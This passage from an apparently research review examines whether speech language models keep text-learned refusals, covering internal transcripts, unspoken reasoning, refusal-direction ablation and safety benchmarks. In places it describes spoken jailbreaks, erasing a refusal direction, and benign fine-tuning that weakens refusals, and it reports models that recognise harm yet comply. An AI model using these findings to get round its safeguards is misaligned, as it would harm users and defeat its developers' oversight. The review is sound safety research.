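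Fang and colleagues report that BayLing-Duplex clearly beat Moshi, answering 46.0 percent of Llama Questions and 18.1 percent of Web Questions correctly, compared with Moshi's 21.0 and 9.2 percent. But Moshi's two scores are identical to the results for Moshi without its inner monologue, and the full Moshi did far better in Kyutai's tests. The comparison is therefore poor evidence that writing in blocks improves answers, although BayLing-Duplex also gave better replies to spoken instructions than Moshi.

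Step-Audio 2, from the Chinese company StepFun, also interleaves text and audio tokens in its output. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Omni is a thinker–talker model whose talker speaks while the thinker is still writing. Its internal text again covers only the reply, but because the model takes turns with the user, it has usually received the whole request before it writes anything.

The thinker–talker design gives information more ways to reach the sound without passing through the text. In Moshi and FLM-Audio, the small network that produces the sound works from a single vector at each step. But Yao and colleagues point out that a talker like Qwen's goes back to the wider context for information.

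A speech model that writes out its reply doesn't keep all of a text model's abilities. *Think, Verbalize, then Speak* (Woo, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared Qwen2.5-Omni with Qwen2.5-7B, a text model of similar size that reasoned step by step. The speech model solved 84.5 percent of grade-school mathematics problems, against 92.7 percent for the text model, and 21.0 percent of college science problems, against 50.7 percent. Part of the gap presumably comes from the speech model's habit of giving short, conversational answers. Even so, text ability can weaken despite the written reply, and refusals might weaken too.

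### Hearing less before writing

All of these designs decide how much of a request the model hears before it has to act. *D2* (2026), which converts turn-based models to full-duplex ones, writes both types with the same formula,

p(Y | X) = ∏ p(Yᵢ | Xᵢ, Hᵢ).

Xᵢ is the user's audio in the i-th unit of the conversation, Yᵢ is the model's output, which may include text, and Hᵢ is the conversation so far. In a turn-based model, a unit is the user's whole turn. In D2's full-duplex mode, a unit can be as short as 80 to 100 milliseconds. At the end of each unit, the model either speaks or stays silent.

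A full-duplex model can wait until the user has finished, but it has to keep deciding to wait based on incomplete speech. Sometimes the last few words make a request harmful, as in "How do I get into an email account that isn't mine?" A model that replies too early has already started the text of a helpful answer before the user says those words.

### Putting instructions and the user's words into the text

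A text stream can hold more than the reply. NVIDIA's *PersonaPlex* (Roy, Raiman and colleagues, 2026) has Moshi's architecture and started from Moshi's weights. Before the conversation starts, the model receives a written description of its role in its text stream, while its own audio channel stays silent. The description might name the company the model works for and list the plans on offer. During the conversation, the text stream again holds each word as the model says it.

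PersonaPlex's written role gives developers a place to state rules, which Moshi lacked. In one test, NVIDIA asked the models, acting as customer-service agents, for things their role did not allow, such as starting an insurance plan that afternoon when enrolment takes 48 hours. GPT-4o rated PersonaPlex's answers 4.5 out of 5 and Moshi's 2.0. The improvement reflects both the written role and 2,250 hours of additional training dialogue. The test also concerned ordinary limits on a service, and following those is easier than maintaining a refusal under pressure from a jailbreak. Roy and colleagues leave further alignment training to future work.

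PersonaPlex still doesn't transcribe the user. Neither does *SALM-Duplex* (2025), which turns a text model into a full-duplex one by adding together the user's audio and the model's own text and speech at each 80-millisecond step. *Enabling Streaming User Transcription in Full-Duplex Speech-to-Speech Models* (Hu, Ferchichi and colleagues, 2026) gives a model of this type a second text output that transcribes the user while the first writes the reply. Both texts go back into the network as input, so the transcript can influence the answer.

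The added transcript had little effect on the conversation. The model took 431 milliseconds to reply instead of 410, and its accuracy on a set of science questions rose from 66.6 to 69.0 percent. It transcribed 10.2 percent of the user's words incorrectly on average, ranging from 3.9 percent for clear audiobook readings to 18.4 percent for recorded meetings. Hu and colleagues wanted the transcript for logging, accessibility and quality monitoring, and did not measure refusals.

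The main difficulty for refusals is that the transcript comes late. The model writes each of the user's words 1.2 seconds after the word begins, because a shorter wait would make recognition worse, but it starts to reply about 0.43 seconds after the user stops. When the reply starts, the transcript is therefore still missing any word that began in the last 0.77 seconds of the request. In the email example, the missing words could easily be "isn't mine", and without them the written request looks harmless, even though the model has already received the audio.

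This model produces speech much as a cascade does, with a separate synthesiser that receives only the words of the reply and the timing of the turns. The speech therefore has to follow the written reply, but the transcript of the user's words arrives late. SpeechGPT has the opposite strengths, since it has the full request in writing but can say something other than what it wrote.

### Reasoning that the user never hears

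Some recent versions of Moshi reason in the text stream. In *Can Speech LLMs Think while Listening?*, Shih, Raj and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Moshi to write a transcript of the user's question, then a chain of reasoning, then the words of its reply, all in its single text stream. The transcript lags the user's speech by 480 milliseconds. Special markers show where the reasoning starts and ends, and Moshi's audio is silent in between. On average, the fine-tuned model was 2.4 times as accurate as the original Moshi on a set of spoken reasoning tasks. Reasoning in speech tokens worked about as well but took twice as many tokens.

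This model looks the best placed of Moshi's descendants to recover refusals from text, because it has the request in writing, can reason about it before answering, and still writes its reply. But it was trained for mathematics, general reasoning, and everyday physical and social situations, so it is unclear whether it would use the extra text to identify a harmful request.

Thinking takes time, so Shih, Raj and colleagues also taught the model to begin before the question ends. They estimate how complete a question is after its first p words as

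ζ(p) = 1 − D(X_N ‖ X_p) / D(X_N ‖ X_0).

X_p is the probability that a language model gives to the correct reasoning and answer after reading the first p of the question's N words, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The score ζ is 0 before the first word and 1 after the last. For "What is the capital of France, is it New York or Paris?", ζ should already be high after "France". In the training examples, the reasoning starts at the first word where ζ reaches 0.95.

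In principle this measure should protect against requests that turn harmful at the end, because ζ stays low until the words that change the right answer from help to a refusal arrive. But the model doesn't calculate ζ during a conversation. It only imitates the timing of its training examples, and in experiments it had trouble learning this timing and often failed to revise its reasoning when new words arrived. Further training on pairs of better and worse responses reduced the delay by about 70 percent without reducing accuracy.

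In that round, the training program compared two responses using only the probabilities of their text tokens, because this made training more stable. Shih, Raj and colleagues took the method from Wu and colleagues, who had used preference training to improve factuality and safety. This kind of training can teach a model to prefer writing a refusal, but it relies on the existing link between text and sound to change the spoken reply too. The comparison doesn't directly penalize speech that fails to match the text.

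Woo and colleagues keep reasoning and speech further apart by using separate models. A large text model reasons, a smaller one turns the reasoning into short sentences suited to speech, and a synthesiser converts those sentences to audio. The audio depends only on the smaller model's text, so the user hears a refusal from the large model only if the smaller one passes it on.

Unspoken reasoning also changes what a developer can learn from reading Moshi's text. In *RetroThinker*, Shih, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained Moshi to check and correct its own reasoning while it is still working on a problem. In one example, the model starts reasoning before the question ends and writes that a rug is five feet wide. It then hears that the rug is five feet wider than a chair, marks the earlier step as wrong and writes a corrected one. Both versions stay in the text stream. In the best configuration,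 this training raised accuracy on spoken mathematics problems by 11 percentage points over ordinary reasoning, at nearly the same delay. But before the final round of training shortened them, delays in the early-reasoning experiments ran from about 6 to 10 seconds, compared with about 0.2 seconds for the original Moshi.

Shih, Peng and colleagues scored the transcribed audio instead of the text stream, because the audio is what the user receives. A safety filter for such a model would also need to distinguish the two, because the text stream can contain a harmful plan that the model generated and then rejected. A filter that treats all of the text as speech would block the refusal that follows.

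## What the models' internals show about hidden transcription

A speech model that writes no transcript of the user's speech, such as Moshi or Yuen and colleagues' retrained AnyGPT, might still work out the user's words internally. If so, any refusals it learned from text could also apply to spoken requests.

Researchers can look for a hidden transcript because a language model works in layers. At each position in the input, every layer produces a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, and passes it to the next layer. The model normally turns only the last layer's hidden states into words.

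### Reading words out of the middle layers

The logit lens is a way of reading a middle layer as if it were the last one. For a hidden state h, it computes

p = softmax(W · Norm(h)),

where Norm rescales h, W is the matrix the model uses to score every token in its vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If a user says "monkey" and the written token *monkey* gets a high probability in a middle layer, the model has the word in a text-like form at that point.

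Sternberg, Maimon and Adi (2026), in *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text*, applied the lens to models that had learned from sequences switching between speech and text in mid-sentence. Nobody had trained these models to transcribe. In one of them, the first layers favoured audio tokens, layers 2 to 25 favoured text, and the last few favoured audio again. The word being spoken was among the lens's ten likeliest tokens 62 percent of the time for short synthetic prompts and 72 percent for natural recordings. (This is a generous count, since a word could turn up at any layer and at any moment while it was being spoken. Random words of similar frequency did much worse.)

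Whether a hidden transcript forms depends heavily on training. Sternberg and colleagues trained several versions of a 3-billion-parameter model and measured the same recovery rate on the synthetic prompts:

| Starting point | Training data | Spoken words recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Text model | Speech, text and one-third mixed sequences | 48.8% |
| Text model | Speech, text and two-thirds mixed sequences | 49.1% |
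| Text model | Speech, text and five-sixths mixed sequences | 2.7% |
| Text model | Speech and text, never mixed | 3.8% |
| Text model | Speech only | 0.2% |
| Random weights | Speech, text and one-third mixed sequences | 2.2% |

Starting from a text model is therefore not enough, and neither is mixing speech with text.

The evidence is thinner for full-duplex models. *Overcoming State Inertia in Full-Duplex Spoken Language Models via Activation Steering* (Chang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) applied the lens to PersonaPlex, which shares Moshi's architecture. While a user asked about the pros and cons of renewable energy, the lens showed *pro* in the middle layers after "their" and *con* after "pros and". These are guesses at the next word rather than a record of the last one, but the model could hardly make them without having identified the earlier words. When a user interrupted, PersonaPlex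 took about 0.6 seconds to start predicting words in the new speech.

The middle layers can also hold more than a transcript would. *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (2026) gives Qwen3-Omni either a recording or a written caption of it that omits the emotion. The model formed concepts such as the speaker's emotion or the source of a sound only when it received the recording, so a user's tone can reach the same layers as the user's words.

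### Whether the model relies on the hidden words

A speech model might contain readable words without using them. Billa first tested for this by comparing the answers of speech models and cascades. A speech model that transcribes internally and then reasons over the words should give the same answers as a cascade, including the same wrong ones. The comparison is only fair if both systems contain the same language model, so Billa built each cascade from the Whisper recogniser and the language model inside the open speech model being tested. For example, Billa compared Ultravox with Whisper plus Llama-3.1-8B.

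The prediction covers tasks for which the transcript is sufficient, or

I(A; Y | T) ≈ 0.

This means that once the transcript T is known, the audio A adds almost no information about the correct answer Y. Recognising a plainly worded harmful request should be such a task, though Billa did not test it.

Ultravox behaved much like its cascade. Their agreement on Cohen's κ, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.93 for classifying news topics, 0.78 for common-sense questions and 0.75 for judging sentiment. When both misclassified a news story, they chose the same wrong topic 96 percent of the time, usually even though the transcription was correct. Qwen2-Audio matched its cascade less well, with scores from 0.54 to 0.85. Phi-4-Multimodal and Gemini 2.0 Flash fell between the two.

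Billa examined the internals of only Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio. In Ultravox's last layer, 34 percent of the tokens that the logit lens produced also occurred in the true transcript, and Qwen2-Audio peaked at 23 percent. To test whether such rough text could support an answer, Billa gave the text from Ultravox to a separate copy of Llama. The copy agreed with Ultravox almost perfectly on news topics (κ = 0.94), since a few keywords are enough to identify the topic. It barely agreed on sentiment (κ = 0.14), since losing one "not" reverses the answer. Harmful requests probably include some that a keyword gives away, such as a request for malware, and some that depend on a few small words, such as "isn't mine" in the earlier email example.

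The next test removed text information and checked whether the models still worked. The method, LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), finds the directions in the hidden states from which a simple linear predictor could recover some property, and deletes them while changing as little else as possible. For a single direction r of length 1, a basic version of this operation is

x′ = x − (x · r) r,

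which leaves x′ with no component along r. Billa deleted 159 dimensions that predicted the first word of each utterance, out of roughly 4,096, at nine layers at once. The table gives accuracy after this and two comparison deletions.

| Deleted from the hidden states | Ultravox, news topics | Ultravox, sentiment | Qwen2-Audio, news topics | Qwen2-Audio, sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.9% | 86.1% | 80.6% | 83.0% |
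| Text (159 dimensions) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Random directions (159 dimensions) | 78.9% | 84.6% | 74.0% | 79.5% |
| Pitch and loudness (2 dimensions) | 70.0% | 70.4% | 75.1% | 79.1% |

The collapse is so complete that it gives only weak support to Billa's conclusion that the models need their internal text representations. The sentiment task has only two answers, so a model that had lost only the user's words should still be right about half the time by guessing. A score of zero suggests that the models stopped giving usable answers. The deletion also continued while the models wrote their answers, so it may have damaged their ability to write as well as their grasp of the question. I think the agreement between Ultravox and its cascade, including their shared mistakes, is better evidence for hidden transcription.

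Even in Ultravox, not all the information passes through the hidden text. A linear predictor could still recover the loudness of the speech from the last layer, so the sound remains available alongside the words. The equivalence also failed in noise. With clean audio, Gemini was 2.0 percentage points more accurate on sentiment than a cascade of Whisper and Qwen2.5-7B, but with background chatter as loud as the speaker, it was 5.6 points less accurate. If Gemini has a hidden transcript, which nobody has checked, noise probably degrades it more than it degrades Whisper's written one, and that would help an attacker who can alter the recording.

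### Similar representations, different answers

Hsu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence*, asked four speech models the same questions in speech and in writing. They matched each written token to its stretch of sound and compared the hidden states using a measure called centered kernel alignment (CKA). For each version of the question, it lists how similar every token's hidden state is to every other's. If K is this table for speech and L the one for text, both centred around zero, then

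CKA = ⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖ ‖L‖).

A value of 1 means that the two versions have the same pattern of similarities.

In Qwen2.5-Omni and MiniCPM-o, the representations of speech and text became similar in the middle layers, as hidden transcription would predict, but the models still answered spoken and written questions differently. On a set of reasoning problems, Qwen2.5-Omni got 72.7 percent right in writing and 59.9 percent in speech. Hsu and colleagues traced the difference to the last six of its 28 layers, using the probability of the correct answer minus that of the most probable wrong answer. This margin averaged 0.135 higher with text for the 233 problems that the model solved only in writing, and 0.230 higher with speech for the 107 that it solved only in speech.

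Most of the gap came from puzzles about chains of people who lie or tell the truth, where accuracy fell from 89.6 percent in writing to 52.0 percent in speech. Spotting harm that builds up over several sentences may also require keeping track of earlier statements. Qwen2-Audio had a different problem, because its speech and text representations never became clearly similar.

This weakens the case that a hidden transcript will lead to refusal. A model could represent a spoken request much as it represents the written one and still fail to refuse it in the later layers. CKA also ignores rotation, so two sets of hidden states can have the same internal pattern but point in different directions. A high CKA score doesn't guarantee that a refusal feature learned from text will respond to speech.

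### Refusal under spoken input

None of the studies so far measured refusal. Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, did. They converted 588 harmful requests into speech and paired each with a harmless question on the same subject. At a given layer, the average hidden state for harmful requests minus the average for harmless ones gives a direction r. They deleted r as in the formula above and measured how the first word of the answer changed, using

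G = log [P(refusal openers) / P(compliance openers)].

Refusal openers include "I'm" and "Sorry", and compliance openers include "Sure" and "Here".

Deleting r at layer 16 of Qwen2.5-Omni lowered the average G on harmful requests from 6.85 to −0.25. A G of 6.85 means a refusal opener is about 940 times as likely as a compliance opener, and a G of −0.25 means it is slightly less likely. Deleting the equivalent direction where audio enters the language model changed G by only 0.013. In all five models tested, the largest effects were in the middle-to-late layers of the language model.

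Foo and Lee then computed r from written requests alone. Deleting it while Qwen2.5-Omni processed speech reproduced 99 percent of the effect. In this model, at least, spoken requests seem to trigger much the same refusal feature as written ones. This result is the best evidence that refusals learned from text can carry over to speech without a written transcript.

The study has two main weaknesses. The recordings were synthetic voices reading benchmark prompts word for word, and the harmless questions came from templates, so r may partly reflect phrasing. With more naturally worded harmless questions, the effect shrank from 7.10 to 1.79. Foo and Lee mention that an internal transcript might explain the carry-over from text, but they didn't test for one.

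A shift in the first word doesn't always change the answer, either. The deletion turned 75 percent of Qwen2.5-Omni's refusals into harmful answers, but only 10 percent of Ultravox's and none of DeSTA2.5's, although G fell by similar amounts in all three. DeSTA2.5 is also given a recogniser's transcript of the request, which may explain its result. But it leaned more strongly towards refusal to begin with, and its developers left the underlying text model unchanged, so either of these could be the reason instead.

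Carry-over probably varies between models. Hsu and colleagues found that LLaMA-Omni's speech and text representations were broadly similar, yet the model refused almost nothing, so Foo and Lee excluded it. In *SARSteer*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to strengthen refusals in Qwen2-Audio and Kimi-Audio by adding a direction to the hidden states. Two directions computed from speech made the models less safe, while one computed from written refusals made them safer. One of the speech directions could be expected to fail, because it pointed from harmful requests towards safe ones, and Foo and Lee found that the opposite direction promotes refusal. The other failure is harder to explain, but it is consistent with Qwen2-Audio's weak alignment between speech and text.

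Some failures seem to happen after the model has detected the harm. *AEGIS* (Liao, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) examined successful spoken jailbreaks in six models. A simple classifier could still distinguish these inputs from harmless ones in the middle and late layers, while the probability of refusal words stayed near zero. The classifier may have relied on differences in style as well as harm. A better hidden transcript might not help much against such attacks, because the model already has information about the risk and doesn't refuse.

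Ordinary training can cause a similar failure. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026) trained Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen2.5-Omni further on harmless recordings, and the refusal signal in the models' late layers faded. In Audio Flamingo 3, training on the same material as text left the signal intact. Roh and colleagues argue that the models still recognise harm, since their audio encoders did not change. The unchanged encoders are weak evidence for this because refusal depends mainly on later layers, but they do indicate that the damage is in the language model rather than in the processing of sound.

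### Less accurate text when the model also speaks

Most of these experiments examined answers in text. A voice assistant also has to produce sound, which can make the text it writes worse. In *Reducing the Output-Mode Gap in Speech Language Models via Joint-Output On-Policy Distillation*, Tan, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave two models spoken mathematics questions. Each model answered once in text only and once with text and speech interleaved. The output-mode gap is the accuracy of the text-only answers minus the accuracy of the internal text written alongside speech.

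| Model | Question set | Text-only answer | Internal text alongside speech | Spoken answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-Audio-2-mini | Spoken-MQA | 75.3% | 32.5% | 28.7% |
| Step-Audio-2-mini | GSM8K | 69.2% | 39.5% | 36.2% |
| Baichuan-Audio | Spoken-MQA | 66.3% | 53.9% | 50.1% |
| Baichuan-Audio | GSM8K | 58.2% | 47.8% | 43.8% |

As in Moshi, the audio a model has just produced influences its next words, and Tan and colleagues based their repair on this. Step-Audio's larger gap may be partly due to the length limit, which counted both audio and text tokens for Step-Audio but only text tokens for Baichuan-Audio. On a different set of questions, asking Step-Audio to reason explicitly widened the gap from 8.2 to 19.0 points.

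The repair uses the model's text-only mode to teach its speaking mode:

1. The model answers a spoken question with interleaved text and speech.
2. At each text position, a frozen copy receives the same question and the text so far, without the audio tokens, and predicts the next text token.
3. Training moves the speaking model's prediction p towards the copy's prediction q by minimising the cross-entropy CE(q, p).
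4. A second penalty keeps the model's audio predictions close to the original ones.

The repair raised the accuracy of Step-Audio's internal text on Spoken-MQA from 32.5 to 58.9 percent, but that of its speech only from 28.7 to 36.2 percent. On GSM8K the text improved by 17 points and the speech became slightly worse. The gap between text and speech accuracy grew from less than 4 points to more than 20 on both sets. Garbled speech and recognition errors may account for some of this increase, but the repaired model's text is a poorer guide to what the user hears. Chou, Zhou and Livescu (2026), in *Quantifying the Generation Modality Gap in Speech-Text Language Models*, saw a milder lag in small models with an inner monologue, where the text improved before the speech during training.

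Refusals may degrade less than arithmetic, because a model usually commits to refusing in its first few words, before its context contains much audio. Tan and colleagues didn't test this. Until somebody does, a developer who checks a speech model's refusals in text-only mode could easily overestimate how often it will refuse aloud.

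## Refusal rates of models with internal text

Several research groups have played plain harmful requests to speech models and counted the refusals. For Moshi, their results range from 17.8 to 91.0 on 0-to-100 scales. Much of this spread comes from differences in scoring, so the numbers can't be used as evidence about internal text without accounting for those differences.

### Moshi's conflicting scores

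Défossez and colleagues tested Moshi on ALERT, a text-model benchmark covering 32 kinds of harm, from hate speech to drugs. They scored only the text that Moshi generated, to make comparison with text models easier. Moshi's safety score was 83.05, against 99.18 for GPT-4.

The other benchmarks draw on AdvBench, a widely used set of short requests for harmful instructions. *VoiceBench* (Chen, Yue and colleagues, 2024) converted 520 of these requests into synthetic speech and counted a reply as a refusal if its text contained a stock phrase such as "Sorry, I cannot". By this count, Moshi refused 44.23 percent. *MTR-DuplexBench* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) arranged the same recordings into conversations of ten requests each and used GPT-4o to judge the answers. Moshi's refusal rate was about 90 percent. *VoiceAssistant-Eval* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) used 512 requests from AdvBench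 and 400 from BeaverTails-Eval, and gave three versions of Moshi safety scores between 17.8 and 27.5.

| Benchmark | Requests | What earned a good score | Moshi |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALERT | 32 categories of harm | Safe text | 83.05 |
| MTR-DuplexBench | 520 spoken AdvBench requests, sampled into 100 conversations | An answer that GPT-4o judged to be a refusal or free of harmful content | 89.5 to 91.0 |
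| VoiceBench | The same 520 recordings, one at a time | A stock refusal phrase in the reply text | 44.23 |
| VoiceAssistant-Eval | AdvBench and BeaverTails-Eval | Safe text, natural speech, and a match between the two | 17.8 to 27.5 |

The lowest scores are the easiest to explain. Wang and colleagues multiplied three separate measurements:

safety score = content × speech quality × consistency.

Content is the share of replies whose text a language model, gpt-oss-20b, judged acceptable. Speech quality is an automatic rating of how natural the voice sounds, and consistency measures how closely a transcript of the speech matches the written reply. Because speech quality counts toward the safety score, a model with a rough voice gets a low score even if it refuses everything.

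| Model | Content | Speech quality | Consistency | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moshika (Moshi with a female voice) | 47.5 | 52 | 71.9 | 17.8 |
| Moshiko (Moshi with a male voice) | 56.1 | 62 | 68.1 | 23.7 |
| Moshika with image input | 58.6 | 56 | 83.8 | 27.5 |
| Kimi-Audio | 91.4 | 52 | 93.5 | 44.4 |
| Freeze-Omni | 92.3 | 88 | 98.2 | 79.8 |
| GPT-4o-Audio | 94.1 | 80 | 99.0 | 74.5 |

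By this measure, GPT-4o-Audio is less safe than Freeze-Omni because its voice sounded less natural, even though its content was slightly safer. The content scores are the ones to compare with refusal rates elsewhere. The two speech-only versions of Moshi score 47.5 and 56.1 on content, not far from the 44.23 percent in VoiceBench.

The remaining gap, between 44 and 90 percent, is harder to explain because both figures come from the same recordings. It is too large to be due to chance, since the first round of each conversation used 100 requests, which gives a margin of error of about 6 points. Moshi also couldn't have been copying its earlier refusals, because it already refused 90.0 percent of requests in the first round.

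The judges probably account for most of it. A stock-phrase count misses a refusal in unusual words, and it also misses an answer that is merely confused. Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the model had avoided harmful content, and a confused answer can pass that test. Moshi does get confused in these conversations. On ordinary factual questions its success rate was 68.0 percent in the first round and averaged only 41.9 percent over ten rounds, while its refusal rate stayed at about 90 percent throughout. If those were all deliberate refusals, one would expect at least some of them to disappear as Moshi lost track of what the user was asking. (Refusing may take less understanding than answering, since a single alarming word can be enough.)

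Moshi probably refuses about half of these requests explicitly, and many of its other answers are too muddled to help anyone. This is a reasonable outcome for the user's safety, though muddled answers will offer protection only until the model improves. It is also a poor sign for the theory that internal text restores refusals.

The ALERT results fit this pattern only loosely. Moshi's average combines very different scores by topic, with 98.12 on biological weapons, 74.98 on theft, 73.68 on cybercrime and 62.95 on cannabis, where GPT-4 also scored only 82.07. AdvBench consists largely of requests for help with crimes and other harmful acts, so Moshi's weakness on such requests may explain part of the difference between the two benchmarks. Text-only models also vary widely on ALERT. Alpaca scored 62.13, Mistral 75.45 and Llama 2 99.98, which suggests that internal text helps only if a model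 has learned to refuse in text.

### The same request in writing and in speech

Comparing text and speech requests within one model avoids much of this trouble. Chen and colleagues gave most of their models the 520 requests twice, once as text and once as speech, and scored the written reply both times. They also built two cascades from the Whisper recogniser and a text model. The last column of the table gives accuracy on spoken four-option multiple-choice questions, where guessing would score 25 percent.

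| Model | Text model inside | Refusals, written request | Refusals, spoken request | Spoken multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade | Llama 3.1 8B | 96.54% | 98.08% | 62.43% |
| Cascade | GPT-4o | 98.27% | 98.27% | 81.69% |
| DiVA | Llama 3 8B | 99.23% | 98.27% | 25.76% |
| Qwen2-Audio | Qwen 7B | 96.73% | 96.73% | 35.72% |
| Mini-Omni2 | Qwen2 0.5B | 92.88% | 57.50% | 24.27% |
| Mini-Omni | Qwen2 0.5B | 86.35% | 37.12% | 24.69% |
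| VITA | Mixtral 8x7B | 95.19% | 26.73% | 25.70% |
| LLaMA-Omni | Llama 3.1 8B | 98.46% | 11.35% | 25.93% |
| Moshi | Helium | not tested | 44.23% | 24.04% |
| GPT-4o-Audio | GPT-4o | not tested | 98.65% | 80.25% |

LLaMA-Omni gives the most informative comparison because one of the cascades uses the same text model, Llama 3.1 8B, and the recogniser that LLaMA-Omni's speech encoder comes from. LLaMA-Omni refused 512 of the 520 requests when they were written but only 59 when they were spoken, whereas the cascade refused 510 of the spoken requests. The recordings were therefore clear enough to recognise, and the text model was able to refuse the requests.

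LLaMA-Omni, Mini-Omni and Moshi also generate the text of their replies, but all three lost or lacked refusals in speech. Reply text alone is evidently not enough to restore refusals, as one would expect if the failure occurs before the model generates its first word.

The written condition is more encouraging for user transcripts. With the same weights, LLaMA-Omni refused 11 percent of the requests when they were spoken and 98 percent when they were written. If it first transcribed what it heard, it might recover much of that difference. But 98 percent is closer to an upper limit than to an estimate of the result, because the experiment replaced the recording with perfect text. A model that transcribes for itself makes mistakes and keeps the recording in its context. It also has the request in its own output, where its training may not have taught it to look for requests it should refuse.

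LLaMA-Omni refused 11 percent of the time, but it did not necessarily give harmful help the other 89 percent. The stock-phrase count can't distinguish a harmful answer from a reply to a misheard question. LLaMA-Omni may have understood very little speech, since it did no better than guessing on spoken multiple-choice questions.

DiVA makes that explanation less convincing, because it also scored at chance on the multiple-choice questions yet refused 98.27 percent of spoken harmful requests. The multiple-choice recordings last about 24 seconds on average and the harmful requests about 5, so a model can fail the questions and still understand the requests. DiVA may differ because of its training, in which it learned to reproduce a text model's answers to the same words, and the text model usually refuses harmful requests. DiVA and Qwen2-Audio also answer only in text, so neither had to learn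 to speak. Learning to speak may have made the other models less cautious, although VoiceBench cannot test this.

Peng and colleagues found a small average gap between written and spoken requests in JALMBench, but that average could hide a few models that do much worse on spoken requests. They also compared discrete audio tokens with continuous features, which are two ways for sound to enter a model. That comparison doesn't show whether the words a model writes while producing its answer make any difference.

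A jailbreak benchmark cannot replace these paired tests. In *Audio Jailbreak*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2025) converted 1,495 written jailbreaks into speech in 118 synthetic voices, keeping only prompts that had already got past ChatGPT's safety filters in writing. A poor result for a model like SpeechGPT would therefore be little evidence of whether its transcript restores refusals to plain requests.

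### Newer models and unspoken reasoning

The large losses in VoiceBench come from models released in 2024, and newer ones do much better on plain requests. *VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presented 8,708 explicitly harmful items in English and Chinese as text, as clean speech, and as speech with varied voices and backgrounds. DeepSeek-V3 judged the open-ended answers and counted safe redirections as refusals. Kimi-Audio, Mimo-Audio, Qwen3-Omni and GPT-4o-Audio each refused more than 91 percent of the items, and their refusal rates fell little from text to speech. Gemini-3-Pro refused more of the English requests in clean audio (92.1 percent) than in text (82.5 percent).

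Two of the models, Mimo-Audio and Qwen3-Omni, also come in thinking variants, which write out their reasoning before answering. If unspoken reasoning restored refusals, these variants should refuse more than the standard ones. On plain requests, the standard versions already refuse nearly everything, so the thinking variants could refuse only slightly more.

Under jailbreaks, the refusal rates of the thinking variants fell further than those of the standard models. VoxSafeBench proposes that once a jailbreak has pushed a model's chain of reasoning off course, the model follows the faulty logic further. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it by editing the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes. The same experiments measured recognising harm separately from refusing it. Gemini-3-Flash labelled 78.4 percent of the English written jailbreaks as unsafe when asked, but refused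 only 17.4 percent of them when it had to respond. A model could likewise write in its reasoning that a request is harmful and still help with it.

The jailbreaks also reversed the usual gap between text and speech. Models complied more often when they read a jailbreak than when they heard it, and persistent attacks over several turns pushed refusals of written prompts below 15 percent for most models. In speech, the models more often gave a short refusal. Turning a spoken jailbreak into text could therefore make a harmful answer more likely from these newer models, even though a transcript would have helped LLaMA-Omni refuse a plain request.

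### When the danger is in the voice

Some spoken requests are harmless as text and become risky only because of who is speaking or listening. For example, an adult can reasonably ask how to drill a hole in a wall, but if a child asks, the safer answer is to get an adult. Wang and colleagues tested such requests with recordings that kept the words the same and changed the voice or the background. Their awareness rate is the share of answers that mention the vocal or background cue and then warn the user or decline. Every model received a reminder that voices and background sounds might matter.

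| Model | Child's voice | Child in the background | Slurred speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mimo-Audio | 4.0% | 1.5% | 11.3% |
| Mimo-Audio, thinking | 2.0% | 6.5% | 11.3% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 0.5% | 0.5% | 12.6% |
| Qwen3-Omni, thinking | 18.5% | 49.3% | 25.9% |
| GPT-4o-Audio | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.7% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 39.5% | 42.5% | 76.1% |
| Best text model, with the cue in writing | 92.5% | 99.5% | 100.0% |

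For the last row, the researchers gave three text models the same words plus a sentence such as "The speaker is a child". The text models responded well almost every time, but GPT-4o-Audio directly answered every request spoken in a child's voice.

A note about the speaker could help here, though an ordinary transcript of the user's words would not. A model could naturally write such a note in its unspoken reasoning. Qwen3-Omni's thinking variant did much better than its standard version on all three cues, but Mimo-Audio's thinking variant did not. Thinking variants are also trained differently, so the extra text may not be what helped Qwen3-Omni. Still, this is the only group of results in which writing more before answering is associated with safer answers to unaltered speech.

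### Base models and safety training

A ranking of speech models by refusal rate would mostly reflect differences other than how much internal text they have.

The LLaMA-Omni2 family makes this plain. Its models share a design, including the way they write their replies, but contain text models of different sizes. In VoiceAssistant-Eval, gpt-oss-20b judged the text of their answers as follows:

| Size of LLaMA-Omni2 (billions of parameters) | Safe content |
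|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12.1% |
| 1.5 | 12.1% |
| 3 | 67.9% |
| 7 | 49.8% |
| 14 | 64.5% |
| 32 | 83.3% |

The scores differ by 71 points within one design. They don't rise steadily with size, so something besides capability must affect them, perhaps how much of each model's original safety training survived its speech training. Even Moshika and Moshiko, which differ mainly in their voices, scored almost 9 points apart. With this much variation, an effect of internal text would have to be very large to be noticeable.

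How developers treat the text model may matter more. Freeze-Omni's developers froze its text model so that speech training could not overwrite its refusals. Freeze-Omni had a content score of 92.3 percent in VoiceAssistant-Eval, and in MTR-DuplexBench it refused between 99.7 and 100 percent of the requests in uninterrupted conversations. DiVA kept its refusals by training on a text model's answers instead. Both methods preserved the refusals of an existing text model, whereas Moshi's text model had none to preserve.

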